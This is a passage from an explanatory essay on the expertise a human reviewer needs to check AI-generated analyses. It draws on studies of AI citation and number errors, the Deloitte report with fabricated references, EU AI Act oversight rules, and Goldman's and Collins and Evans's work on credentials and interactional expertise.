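# What expertise a person needs to check AI-generated analyses

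## What it means to check an AI-generated analysis

An AI-generated analysis is a report, statistical study, mathematical proof or other work in which an AI system reaches conclusions from sources, data, code or argument. Many organisations ask a human reviewer to read and approve such work before others rely on it. The approval is only as reliable as the reviewer's ability to notice errors, so it matters what the reviewer knows. Evidence on what reviewers need to know comes from the sociology of expertise, experiments on peer review (in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication), and experiments in which non-experts judge the work of AI systems.

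Checking an AI-generated analysis can take much longer than producing it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research partnerships between people and AI, notes that an AI system can produce a data analysis within moments, while finding out whether it is reliable may mean reading the original sources, testing assumptions, reproducing a result or consulting another expert. The length of an answer is a poor guide to the effort of checking it, because even a short answer can rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate.

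### An example: the clinic report

In this invented example, a health insurer pays for a programme at one clinic in which nurses visit patients with many recent hospital stays, review their medicines and book their follow-up appointments. The insurer gives an AI system the clinic's records and asks whether the programme works. The system produces a twelve-page report with the conclusion that the programme cut hospital admissions by 30% and a recommendation to extend it to every clinic in the region.

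That conclusion rests on several claims, a claim being one statement that can be right or wrong separately from the others:

- A published trial of a similar programme found fewer readmissions.
- The 400 patients who joined had 800 admissions in the year before joining and 560 in the year after.
- The figures show that the programme caused the fall.
- It did so because nurses caught medication errors before patients became ill enough to need a hospital.
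- The programme is worth its cost.

The reviewer checks the claim about the published trial by comparing it with the trial paper. This takes access to the paper and enough vocabulary to see that readmission within 30 days and admissions over a year are different quantities. People often misreport sources even without AI. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found that 16.9% misrepresented the source in some way and 8.0% of all quotations did so seriously. One of their milder examples is a paper that referred to "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. AI systems make similar errors. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI-written search summaries with the pages the summaries cited, and about 11% did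 not match, mostly because no cited page mentioned the claim. Some of these mismatches arose only because the researchers' software skipped social media and video pages, and on the most generous assumption the figure drops to 5.3%.

Checking the admission counts requires someone who can read code, because the reviewer has to re-run the calculation or at least trace each number to the run that produced it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents, which are AI systems that run experiments and write up the results. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Checking only whether a number appeared anywhere in the output missed 87–95% of these misattributed figures. In the clinic report, 560 could be a genuine count of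 emergency admissions, compared with 800 admissions of every kind. The other routine checks are old ones. *Causal evidence in health decision making*, a methods paper, lists reproducing the input data, doing calculations by hand and trying extreme values.

Even if the counts are right, the inference from them can fail, because the patients joined after an unusually bad year. People selected at their worst tend to do better afterwards with or without help, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Langer, Shaw and Glover (2026), in *Digital health tools and point solutions*, describe it as one of the standard ways vendors of health programmes overstate their savings. They also warn about participants who select themselves, other programmes running at the same time, and badly matched comparison groups. Spotting any of these problems takes knowledge of research design.

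A case close to the clinic report occurred in New Jersey, where the Camden Coalition ran a programme for patients with very high use of health care. Admissions fell steeply after patients enrolled. But in *Health Care Hotspotting*, a randomised trial of the programme, 62.3% of the patients who received it were readmitted within 180 days, against 61.7% of those who did not. The before-and-after comparison had "misleadingly suggested" a fall of 38 percentage points, since admissions in the control group had declined similarly. A reviewer who confirmed every citation and re-ran all the code would still have accepted the wrong conclusion. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *What the ‘hotspotting’ disappointment teaches us about health care*, some people who study care for complex patients had been quietly sceptical because they saw that the early results had no control group.

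Even the trial left room for argument. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included Camden Coalition staff, reanalysed data from 782 participants and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more in the programme. A reviewer has to decide whether that analysis recovers a real effect or reintroduces self-selection, which is harder than checking whether there was a control group.

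Clinicians are the people to judge whether nurses could plausibly have prevented admissions by catching medication errors. They would ask how many of these patients' admissions have such causes, and whether admissions could fall this much so soon. Health economists call this kind of review face validity and keep it separate from other checks. *Model Transparency and Validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012), guidance written for the profession, has experts assess a model's structure, data sources, assumptions and results, with separate tests for the accuracy of the code and the fit with real-world outcomes. Comparison with outcomes is among the strongest forms of validation. Plausibility ranks lower because, as happened with Camden, a programme can attract wide attention in health care before a trial has tested it.

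*Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain* gives an example of this. Its researchers asked specialists in decision modelling and in loneliness to review the model's concept and inputs, checked formulas and links against a technical checklist, and compared predicted life expectancy with national statistics. The prediction was slightly high, which they traced to their assumption that everyone enters the model free of disease, though many 61-year-olds are not. ISPOR, the professional society behind the 2012 guidance, is now revising it, and its *Model Validation II Task Force* gives "the advent of AI" as one of the reasons.

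### Checking and judging

A health economist can verify the programme's cost per admission avoided. But the claim that the programme is worth its cost, unlike the other claims, also depends on what else the insurer could buy and on its goals, which might be lower spending, better access for poorer patients or a benefit that employers like. Langer and colleagues therefore advise buyers to settle their goals before they look at a vendor's evidence.

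Frederickson, in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, a paper for a health economics conference in November 2026, defines verification as checking whether an output matches a target specified beforehand. Judgment means choosing the target, or choosing which kind of error to tolerate more of. Where the task is judgment, adding a human reviewer solves nothing until someone makes the decision rule explicit. A reviewer who signs the clinic report has at best verified the admission counts, and the signature can only express agreement on the question of worth. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, a proposal for reforming peer review, adds that choosing goals depends on values, which belong to the people who have to live with the outcomes. Expertise gives the reviewer no special authority over that choice.

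Competent reviewers can disagree about whether a claim is supported. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, asked experts to judge this for particular claims, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the claims was that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy deficit in the structure of the UN Security Council. Whether that is supported depends on how many states have to say so, and how openly. In the studies of medical quotations that measured agreement, the average was 0.73, on a different but comparable statistic. The clinic report also contains vague words, such as "similar" in "a similar programme", and two reviewers could disagree about them without either having missed anything. So counting the errors that a reviewer catches makes sense only where people can agree on what an error is.

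### What fluent text hides

Reviewers short of time used to be able to treat clumsy writing as a hint to look harder at a paper. In papers that people wrote unaided, poor writing tended to go with poorer research, as Mathijs de Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, explains in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). Clumsy writing never proved that the research was poor, but it was easy to notice, even for a reviewer who knew little about the subject.

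In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether complex writing still indicates quality. They scored preprints (papers posted before peer review) for long words and long sentences, then checked which had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Publication is a rough proxy for quality, but the pattern also appeared in reviewers' scores from a large machine learning conference. The AI systems of mid-2024 are long out of date, however. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) uses the term "polished mediocrity" for a hasty study that presents thin results with confident prose, clean figures and tidy references.

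Reviewers can learn to ignore a misleading cue. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 reviews from the same conference and found that the weight reviewers gave to elaborate general vocabulary fell from 0.142 in 2018 to about zero in 2025. An automated rater with fixed settings kept giving it the old weight. Reviewers who ignore the cue still have to assess the substance, and there is no shortcut for that. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that some will instead judge by the author's pedigree and institution. An AI-written report has no author with a pedigree, so readers are left to rely on the reviewer's title.

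Much of what reviewers now read has passed through an AI system. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked words that language models overuse through 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimate that 77% of the papers from 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing or editing, and 89% of those from December 2025. The estimate includes papers where AI only corrected the grammar, and it does not mean that an AI system did the analysis. A stricter count, described in Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), found that 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025 had at least one passage that a detector classed as AI-written. Only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear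 of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

Journals are easy to count because they are public, but outsiders can't run the same count on reports that circulate within insurers, consultancies and ministries. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that organisations increasingly rely on results from AI agents, and that people who read an agent's report often never see the code or files behind it.

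### Detection rate, mismatch and false assurance

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of an analysis's errors that the reviewer notices. It depends on both the reviewer and the kind of claim. A cardiologist, for example, may catch most of the clinical errors in the clinic report but hardly any of the errors in its code. A mismatch occurs when the reviewer's expertise does not cover the claim being checked. False assurance is the gap between how reliable readers think an approved analysis is and how reliable it actually is.

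A hypothetical example shows how the three connect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims (20%) are wrong, and the reviewer strikes out every error they notice and never rejects a correct claim.

| | No review | Reviewer catches 70% | Reviewer catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that remain | 200 | 60 | 180 |
| Claims that pass | 1,000 | 860 | 980 |
| Share of passed claims that are wrong | 20% | about 7% | about 18% |

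In general, if a share *e* of the claims is wrong and the reviewer detects a share *d* of the wrong claims, the share of wrong claims among those that pass is *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*). The reviewer who catches 10% does barely better than no review. But readers can't tell from an approval which reviewer gave it. If they assume it was the better reviewer but it was the worse one, they will expect 7% of the claims to be wrong when 18% are.

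An error rate of 20% is plausible. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues had scientists check 102 statements from three reports by Kosmos, their company's AI system for research, and 79.4% were accurate. Newer systems may well do better. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. There were few of these (the percentages imply 19), and interpretation is also where scientists are most likely to disagree in good faith. Still, if 42% of such claims are wrong, the formula gives about 18% wrong after the better reviewer and 40% after the worse one, so the false assurance from a mismatch doubles to about 22 percentage points.

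Real reviewers also reject correct claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker to trace numbers to their source, and in a new sample, 57% of the claims it could not certify were in fact traceable. Treating those traceable claims as false would discard good work and leave a larger share of errors in what remains. Some errors also matter more than others. The clinic report's conclusion depends on the inference from the admission counts, so a reviewer who finds four wrong page numbers but misses the lack of a control group has a good detection rate and has still approved a wrong conclusion.

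Published advice on who should review leans towards subject knowledge. Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Research with AI?*, went through 40 studies of AI use in research, and the skill that came up most often was expertise in the subject combined with oversight of the AI's output. That is a count of what researchers recommend, though, and says little about which reviewers catch errors. Four views compete:

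- A qualified person should sign off, someone whose licence, degree or rank vouches for their competence and who answers for the result.
- The reviewer must be fluent in the exact field of the analysis, with what sociologists call interactional expertise, whether or not that person could do the field's work.
- Each claim should go to a different kind of checker, so that a programmer tests the code, a statistician the inference and a clinician the proposed cause.
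- A non-expert can judge with the right procedure, which is the hope behind scalable oversight, the research on how people can supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they.

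## The view that a qualified person should sign off

People who commission an analysis often can't judge it, but they can check whether the person who approves it holds a licence. In the clinic example, the insurer's managers could look up a doctor or an actuary in a professional register within minutes. They would have to ask someone who understands regression to the mean whether that doctor does too. A credential (a degree, licence, rank or title that people take as a sign of expertise) saves them from having to ask, because examiners who know the field have already tested its holder.

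Regulators can also discipline a licensed doctor or engineer who approves careless work, and clients can sue. That gives the professional a reason to check a report properly, to ask a colleague about the parts they don't understand, or to refuse to sign. Professional codes commonly include a duty to stay within one's competence, so on this view managers needn't work out which expertise each claim requires, because the professional will do it for them. That may be too hopeful, since a clinician who has never heard of regression to the mean wouldn't know to ask a statistician about it.

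Large institutions also need a rule that different managers will apply in the same way to thousands of documents. A contract can require approval by a licensed physician, and an auditor can later confirm that one approved. If the rule instead required approval by someone who really understands the document, whoever picks the reviewer would have to decide who qualifies.

### What the rules require

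The European Union's AI Act has the most general legal standard for people who oversee AI systems. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work.

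Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching a face on camera to a database. With some exceptions, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The two can have the same background, though, which makes them likely to miss the same things.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Even after these dates, the clinic report would probably fall outside the high-risk list, because the AI system evaluates a programme and does not make decisions about individuals.

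The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out. Under one of them, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. Human review therefore already has a legal effect in Europe, but the Article sets no standard of competence for the reviewer.

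The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is ethics guidance for US lawyers who use generative AI. It is advisory, since the states discipline lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts. They stay responsible for the work, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the rest.

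Neither rule specifies what expertise is needed to check each kind of claim. For a tool that ranks job applicants, Article 26 leaves the employer to decide whether "competence" means knowing the job, the statistics of error rates or discrimination law. The bar's opinion can rely on the licence because lawyers mostly use AI for legal work, but the same lawyer also signs briefs that may rest on an estimate of lost earnings or a medical study. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, practitioners warn that oversight depends on a person with enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something is wrong. AI literacy would lead a reviewer to expect invented references, but it would be much less help in noticing a missing control group.

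### What a credential tells a reader

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined how much a credential is worth to someone who can't judge the work. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including formal credentials
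- signs of interest or bias
- track records, meaning how often each expert has been right before

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who can't tell whether the technical premises are true. A novice can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. It is easier to find out whether an expert has an interest in the conclusion. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

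Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement. Examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental, so a degree is only as good as the examiners' knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was in doubt even though the profession relied heavily on credentials.

Agreement among experts has a weakness of its own, which Goldman shows with probabilities. Suppose expert X believes a claim H. The strength of that evidence is the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies the result by

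P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, this fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. In Goldman's example, a guru's thousand devoted followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even if the guru is usually right.

The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who approves an AI system's work. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, approval from a reviewer with detection rate *d* multiplies the odds that a claim is right by 1/(1 − *d*). Approval more than triples the odds if the reviewer catches 70% of errors, but raises them by only about a tenth if the reviewer catches 10%. The reader therefore needs to know *d*, and a licence gives at best a rough idea of it. Experiments on rank, degrees and experience can test how rough that idea is.

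Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can assess them because some claims that only experts can judge today will be easy for anyone to judge later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will see whether the astronomers were right. A car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can also tell that the car runs after the repair. Someone who keeps getting such questions right, when there were countless possible wrong answers, must know something about the subject.

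If people with proven records train and certify others, it is reasonable to expect the trainees to be good as well. This is the best defence of credentials in Goldman's paper, but it leaves the credential at least one step away from the records that support it. Goldman adds that some experts train people better or certify them more strictly than others.

Reviewers of analyses seldom get a track record that outsiders can see, because a wrong report can go unnoticed for years. The early figures from Camden, for example, stood until a randomised trial overturned them. This is one reason institutions rely on credentials instead. They could build track records themselves by planting known errors in documents and counting how many each reviewer finds.

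Readers of an approved report are also worse off than Goldman's novice, who hears two experts argue, because they usually see only one name and no dissent. Some philosophers doubt that comparing two experts helps either. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, argues that novices who try to pick the right expert won't reliably end up with a better-justified judgment, and recommends giving up the search for a solution.

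### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. This is a set of rules and software that can suspend or cut welfare payments when job seekers miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Among other things, the department wanted to know whether the system complied with social security law. Deloitte delivered a short Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a long final report in July, which the department published.

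Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors. Accounting Times reported that he had come across fabricated material attributed to his colleagues, and Fortune (2025) reported that he alerted the media. On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of problems, which the department later released under freedom of information law. Deloitte had attributed two nonexistent books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and cited one of them on five pages. It had also cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that did not appear to exist. It had given a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about modular software design, but according to the journalist, Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

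The Deloitte report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The replacement version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes that had appeared in the original (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

It is hard to establish what review the original report had passed, because the released letters contain no account of who checked the references before delivery. The department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to Deloitte that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance", but the department also published the report with the false references in place. On the second page of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm states that it had not followed Australia's auditing and assurance standards and that nobody should rely on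 the work as legal advice. Two pages later, a footnote cites one of the nonexistent books. The title suggests a formal audit, so a reader who saw only the title and the firm's name would have assumed much more checking than Deloitte had promised.

The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it conceded to the Department of Finance that this had probably contributed to the errors. Rishniw complained that Deloitte had never told her own department that AI was the cause. She demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte did.

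After the public scandal, Deloitte reviewed both documents again under its Chief Risk Officer. It corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The department published the new version on 3 October 2025 and replaced it four months later. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) says the replacement was "to address identified corrections" but doesn't list them, so Deloitte's second review apparently left something to correct.

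Rudge rejected the claim that the recommendations still stood, saying in PQ Magazine's *AI errors 'star' in Deloitte report* that nobody could trust them when the report rested on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". He and Deloitte may each be right about different claims. A finding that the software contains a fault depends on the code, so a false footnote does not change it, but a statement about what welfare law requires depends on the legal sources.

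Catching most of these errors took very little expertise. An assistant with a library catalogue could have discovered that the books did not exist. Apparently nobody had done that search, so it mattered that Rudge knew what his colleagues had and hadn't written. The Carney citation was harder to catch, since the reviewer would have had to read the article or know its argument. The case is good evidence that a respected name doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the references. But it is a single case, which people heard about because it went wrong, and it gives little evidence of how many errors a qualified reviewer catches when they do check.

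Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described another case in which a health report for a Canadian province attributed fake studies to real researchers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund in October 2026 over fake references and wrong sums in a report on universities.

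Council papers revealed double counting and an overstatement of NZ$21.5 million in a report on staffing at Wellington's city council, according to News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report…* (2026). The mayor did not say which parts AI had written, so it is unclear whether AI caused those errors. But people hire accountants to add up costs correctly, so a lack of relevant expertise at the firm can't explain the failure. More likely, the people with that expertise did not use it on those figures.

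### Whether sign-off has to catch errors

Required review may also do harm by making people comfortable with systems they should not be using. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviewed suggests that people mostly can't. The policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security and lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person overseeing the algorithm rather than on the agency or the vendor.

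Green proposes to put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. Green was writing about algorithms that inform government decisions, often about individuals. A reviewer with a week to read one report is in a better position than an official with minutes per case, but Green's demand for evidence can easily be applied to both. An insurer that relies on a doctor's signature could be asked to show that doctors notice the errors that matter in such reports.

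Defenders of sign-off can reply that a signature is worth having even from a reviewer who catches few errors, because someone has to explain, correct and pay for a report that turns out to be wrong. The Australian department knew whom to contact and had a corrected report within weeks. Without an accountable firm, it would have had nobody to ask for a refund.

The reply is sound but limited, because this kind of accountability begins only once somebody finds the error. The Australian error came to light because an outside academic happened to know the people cited. A firm's incentive to check beforehand therefore depends on the chance that an outsider will find its mistakes. If outsiders exposed one faulty report in ten, and each exposure cost the firm 22% of its fee, the expected penalty on a A$440,000 contract would be less than A$10,000, excluding damage to its reputation. A thorough check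 of the law, the code and the references could easily cost more.

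## The view that the reviewer must be fluent in the exact field

The people who quietly doubted the early results from the Camden programme were specialists in care for patients with complex needs. A doctor from another specialty would hold a licence covering all of medicine, but could have read the published reports on the programme without hearing of those doubts.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough fluency in the field's language to make sound technical judgements. A gravitational-wave physicist with contributory expertise can build part of a detector, do calculations or help write the papers. People who do the work also have interactional expertise, because they need the language to learn their craft, but a few people have it without being able to do the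 work. On this view a reviewer needs only interactional expertise, but in the exact field of the analysis.

The idea grew partly out of Collins's own fieldwork. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences for about ten years. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus, but he could talk about the physics with physicists over lunch and do "a pretty good job of it".

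### What people learn by talking

Fluency takes so long because much of a field's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its members act on it without having written it down. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode, as that group did. This kept the connecting wire short, which was essential, but scientists could copy the arrangement without knowing why it worked. Until the explanation became common knowledge, a reviewer with only the written description would probably have approved a design that failed.

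Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, accept that a group can't develop a field's language without doing the work. If nobody played tennis, there would be no tennis talk to learn. But they argue that an individual can learn to understand the work from talk alone. The boldest form of this claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that no test using only language could distinguish a person with maximal interactional expertise from a practitioner. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, imagines someone blind and in a wheelchair since birth who, through long conversations with players alone, comes to understand tennis as well as a lifelong player does. He and Evans proposed the hypothesis to provoke experiments and don't insist that it is true. They have since conceded that some conditions present from birth may affect how the brain develops and so limit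 what a person can learn this way.

They test the idea with imitation games. A judge reads written answers from two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell them apart. In small experiments, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. The result fits the theory, because blind people spend their lives in conversation with sighted people, whereas most sighted people seldom talk to blind people.

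An argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish better illustrates what interactional expertise could do for a reviewer. Barish was the director of LIGO, the large American project to detect gravitational waves. Its prototype had arms 40 metres long, and the full detector's arms were to be 4 kilometres long. Barish said that no unknown source of noise could keep LIGO from its planned sensitivity, because the prototype was already quiet enough and the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which LIGO would need to fill its long arms with light, and it had not. He then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish answered, "Of course", but he thought such noise would take hard work to remove and was not a fundamental obstacle.

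The question exposed an untested assumption but not a fatal flaw, since LIGO later detected gravitational waves in 2015. Collins had found the assumption without doing any calculation. He drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, which he knew from years spent among these scientists.

Collins and Evans think that peer review would be impossible without this kind of expertise. Each specialist masters only one or two of a field's practical techniques, so reviewers have rarely done the exact work they are judging. Committees that decide on technical projects are in the same position. Collins sat in on such meetings at the US National Science Foundation, where the members discussed results that others had obtained and ran no experiments or calculations themselves.

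### The periodic table of expertises

Collins and Evans use what they call a periodic table to classify the kinds of expertise that bear on public decisions about technology. One row runs from little knowledge to a lot. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes the stages in that row. The lowest is "beer-mat" knowledge, enough for a pub quiz. The next is what people learn from journalism and popular books, followed by primary source knowledge, which comes from reading research papers. Interactional and contributory expertise are the highest.

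The most important step for a reviewer is moving from primary source knowledge to interactional expertise, because more reading isn't enough to get there. A clinician who prepared for the clinic report by reading ten papers on hospital readmissions could check its citations competently, but might not know that specialists had stopped believing two of those papers.

Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts and their claims meta-expertise. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their book, divides meta-expertise into external and internal kinds. The external kinds need no technical knowledge. They include the everyday social skill people use to choose between politicians or salespeople, and their knowledge of the people around them. The internal kinds rest on understanding the subject, as when an architect recommends tiles without being able to lay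 them.

In *Transmuted Expertise* (2011), Collins and Martin Weinel distinguish sharply between the two. People who have had no sustained contact with a field can use social skill to choose between experts, but they can't judge the technical matter itself. *Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide to these ideas, is a little more hopeful. It says non-experts judge experts more reliably if they combine several strategies, though each has its problems. In the clinic example, the insurer's managers could use such strategies to pick a reviewer, but the reviewer would need the internal kind to check the report.

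The internal kinds involve someone who knows more judging someone who knows less. They suit a professor marking a student's essay better than a reviewer checking the work of an AI system that has taken in far more of the literature.

### The two imitation games

In the mid-2000s Collins tested his own fluency. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions and emailed them to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

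The rules helped Collins by excluding mathematical questions, and nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised his doctorate. Collins and Evans add that someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The result shows that Collins could produce convincing answers in words, but it is weaker evidence that he could spot a wrong answer, which is what a reviewer has to do.

A more elaborate game in 2015 measured both. B. S. Sathyaprakash, a physicist at Cardiff, set eight new questions. One asked whether astronomers could work out the position and distance of a source from a continuous signal in a single detector. Nine people answered: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. The markers saw all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does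 not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each person could score at most 32. Later Collins also asked two physicists from another university, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, to mark the answers.

| Who answered | 4 specialists | Collins | 2 social scientists who knew his work | 2 ordinary social scientists | One outside physicist | The other outside physicist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
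| Specialists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 19 | 25 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 13 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 |
| *Specialists' lead over neighbouring physicists* | *8* | *10* | *4* | *2* | *7* | *1* |

Each column shows the average marks from one kind of marker. The specialists rated their own colleagues and Collins well above everyone else. They gave the physicists from neighbouring fields 19, or about 2.4 per question, not far above the 2 that meant "unconvincing". These physicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and the best of them had gone to seminars on gravitational waves and read papers on the subject for review committees, but apparently that wasn't enough.

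The ordinary social scientists gave all four groups scores between 17 and 20, and they put Collins slightly ahead of the real specialists. To someone outside the field, a good answer and a mediocre one looked about equally expert. If such a person approved an AI-generated analysis in this field, their approval would be weak evidence that it was right.

The two outside physicists matter most for choosing a reviewer, because a manager who asked for "a physicist" could have got either one. The first gave the specialists 7 points more than the neighbouring physicists, while the second gave them only 1 point more. The first also rated Collins 6 points below the specialists, and no other marker came close to that gap. Collins found this puzzling and suspected that differences in style played a part. The physicist may also have noticed a lack of practical knowledge that the specialists had missed,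 but one person's marks aren't enough to show that.

Recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one. The social scientists who knew Collins's work scored only 17 when the specialists marked their answers, but as markers they gave the specialists 4 points more than they gave the neighbouring physicists. They may have picked up some of the physics from his books. The neighbouring physicists would have been the best markers to test, since they resemble the reviewer an organisation is likely to find when it can't get a specialist, but they only answered questions.

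All these numbers come from one to four markers per column, eight questions and a single field, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. Collins also designed the game, took part in it, marked his own answers and interpreted the results. (He gave himself 28, though he did the marking four months later and recognised only two answers as his.) Finally, the marks measure whether an answer sounded like the work of someone who knew the field. Measuring how often markers detect errors would have required them to look for known errors.

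### Whether talk without practice is enough

The Physics World reviewer argued, against Collins and Evans, that a professional physicist from a different field would judge a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass an imitation game. Such a physicist knows basic physics and has experience with mathematics, instruments and data. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, and the reviewer complained that they had left the idea undeveloped. In *Expertise revisited II*, they and Weinel later split it into technical expertise that a person carries over from another field and an ability to judge others that carries over in the same way.

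The dispute is largely about mathematics. Collins and Evans defended the ban on mathematical questions by saying that physicists don't do mathematics when they referee papers or sit in meetings, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to the work.

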